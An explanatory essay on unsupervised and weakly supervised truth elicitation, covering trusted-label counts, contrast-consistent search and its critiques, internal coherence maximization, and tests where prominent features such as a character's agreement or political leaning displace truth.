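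### How many trusted labels are enough

If Li and Cai's two cases are the only possibilities, one exact label is enough to tell which truth applies, because u/2 + v always has the same sign as v. In general, the developer estimates ⟨f*, g − s⟩ by multiplying each trusted label by the difference g − s and averaging the products. The number of labels needed to find the sign of the gain grows with the inverse square of the gain's size, so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels.

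Choosing the best mixture of m supervisors takes more labels, but not as many as learning the task from scratch. Because the student is linear, this amounts to mixing m students, one trained by each supervisor. They differ from one another in at most m − 1 independent directions, so the developer only has to estimate the truth along those directions. The expected extra risk from choosing imperfect weights is at most

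v²d/n

where n is the number of trusted labels and v² limits their average square. The number d measures how many of the directions other assumptions leave unresolved, and it need not be a whole number. With five supervisors, labels of +1 and −1, and no other assumptions, d is at most 4. The extra risk with 400 trusted labels is then at most 0.01, whether the student has 100 features or 4,096.

This assumes that the developer has enough unlabeled data to measure the students' outputs accurately. In Li and Cai's simulations, the extra risk was close to its predicted value and roughly doubled when d doubled. They also counted how many trusted labels were needed to judge the signs of several gains at once, with a 10% chance of getting any sign wrong. When every gain depended on the same unknown number, 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 gains. When the unknown numbers were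 independent, the requirement rose from 175 to 749 labels over the same range.

The trusted labels must come from the same mix of inputs as the task, not just from easy claims. Random sampling can still miss rare cases. If the supervisors make a serious error on a kind of claim that makes up one in 1,000 claims, a random sample of 1,000 trusted labels has a 37% chance of including no claims of that kind.

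### Looking for truth through consistency

Another approach assumes that true answers are logically consistent. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used this idea in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that represents truth.

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, one that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No".
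2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the final word itself does not dominate the comparison.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true.

The training loss for each pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero. Even a probe with zero loss may have "true" and "false" reversed, because swapping them throughout does not change the loss.

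CCS relies on few other features in a language model sharing truth's consistency. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the loss itself does not single out truth. For any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe has zero loss if it gives that number to the "Yes" text and the other number to the "No" text. More generally, swapping the probe's outputs for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, on any single question reverses the answer without changing the loss. Any set of answers to 1,000 questions can therefore have the same loss as the correct set.

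A linear probe cannot express most of these functions, so the representation helps determine which one it finds. CCS therefore depends on the inductive bias it would need to test. It finds the most prominent consistent feature, which could be truth or what people believe. People's beliefs can also be consistent, since a person who answers "yes" to a question will usually reject the answer "no".

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove prominent distracting features before the search. The original method already removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts by subtracting each group's average. Cluster-norm first clusters similar pairs, then normalizes each cluster separately, which can also remove other prominent features. This helps if truth is the next most prominent feature, which isn't guaranteed.

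### Searching for coherent labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), introduced by Wen and colleagues in 2025, applies a consistency test to a whole set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. It gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − I(D)

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label after reading the others as examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled true. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the method could score highly by giving every item the same label.

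The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor early guesses, but it becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on.

Models trained on the resulting labels matched models trained on correct labels on grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. ICM also reached the same 80% accuracy as correct labels on guessing which blog post a man had written. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model from 5,000 unlabeled pairs of replies, and used that reward model to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and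 safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

To find a case where ICM should fail, Anthropic invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun. Anthropic adds that the standard version cannot handle long inputs, because the model has to read many labeled examples at once.

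*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, so the most coherent answers also have the shortest description under the pretrained model. Preferring them acts as regularization. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to which answers are likely, because it learned from the largest available sample of data.

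That guarantee concerns the data, which people wrote, and an error that many people make can also have a short description. Suppose a model gives the correct labels an average probability of 0.90 and an overseer's labels 0.92, with little variation between items. Over 1,000 labels, the overseer's take about 32 fewer bits to encode. If neither set contains a contradiction, ICM scores the overseer's higher.

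Logical constraints can rule out some of the supervisor's error patterns. A supervisor who judges each answer separately might accept both the correct answer and a confident wrong one to the same question, which ICM would count as a contradiction. If the supervisor instead picks the more confident of two answers, the labels don't contradict each other, even when they are wrong.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, researchers reran the comparison with simpler methods and correct labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels outperformed the unsupervised methods. The researchers suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, whereas unsupervised methods mainly bring out what it has already learned. They also warn that unsupervised methods may fail where a human belief is consistent, prominent and wrong.

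### Tests with competing features

Canavan and colleagues tested this concern with Llama 3.1 models. They compared CCS, a method that uses the largest principal component, and repeated prompting in which a model labels its own examples. They also trained a probe on correct labels for an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers), hoping it would transfer to harder tasks.

In one test, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. A character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Other versions added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. The methods lost the most accuracy with the character's agreement, which was the most prominent of the three features.

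Another test used political statements that could be sorted by either factual accuracy or political leaning. The prompt specified which to use, but most methods sorted by political leaning either way, so they did well only when that was the goal. On comments from news sites, most methods similarly favored toxicity over other features. A developer who checked only whether the answers were coherent might not notice that the method had used the wrong feature.

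Truth can also become less prominent when most examples have the same label. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to recognize malicious computer commands on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. If a feature is +1 for safe commands and −1 for malicious ones, its variance is 1 in a balanced set but about 0.04 when 99% of the examples are safe. When all of them are safe, the variance is zero, and subtracting the average removes the feature.

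Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. No method performed reliably across these tests. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding correct labels from an easier task, sometimes helped but did not solve the problem.

An unsupervised search may still be useful for producing candidate rules, which a developer can compare using a few trusted labels. Suppose the search finds both the truth and the overseer's rule, and they disagree on 5% of claims. A random sample of 60 claims has about a 5% chance of containing no disagreement. But the developer can compute both rules' answers to every claim, so it is more efficient to get trusted labels only for the claims where the answers differ. The overseer gets those claims wrong, so the labels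 have to come from someone or something more reliable. If the truth is not among the candidates, the developer can only learn which wrong rule fits the labels better.
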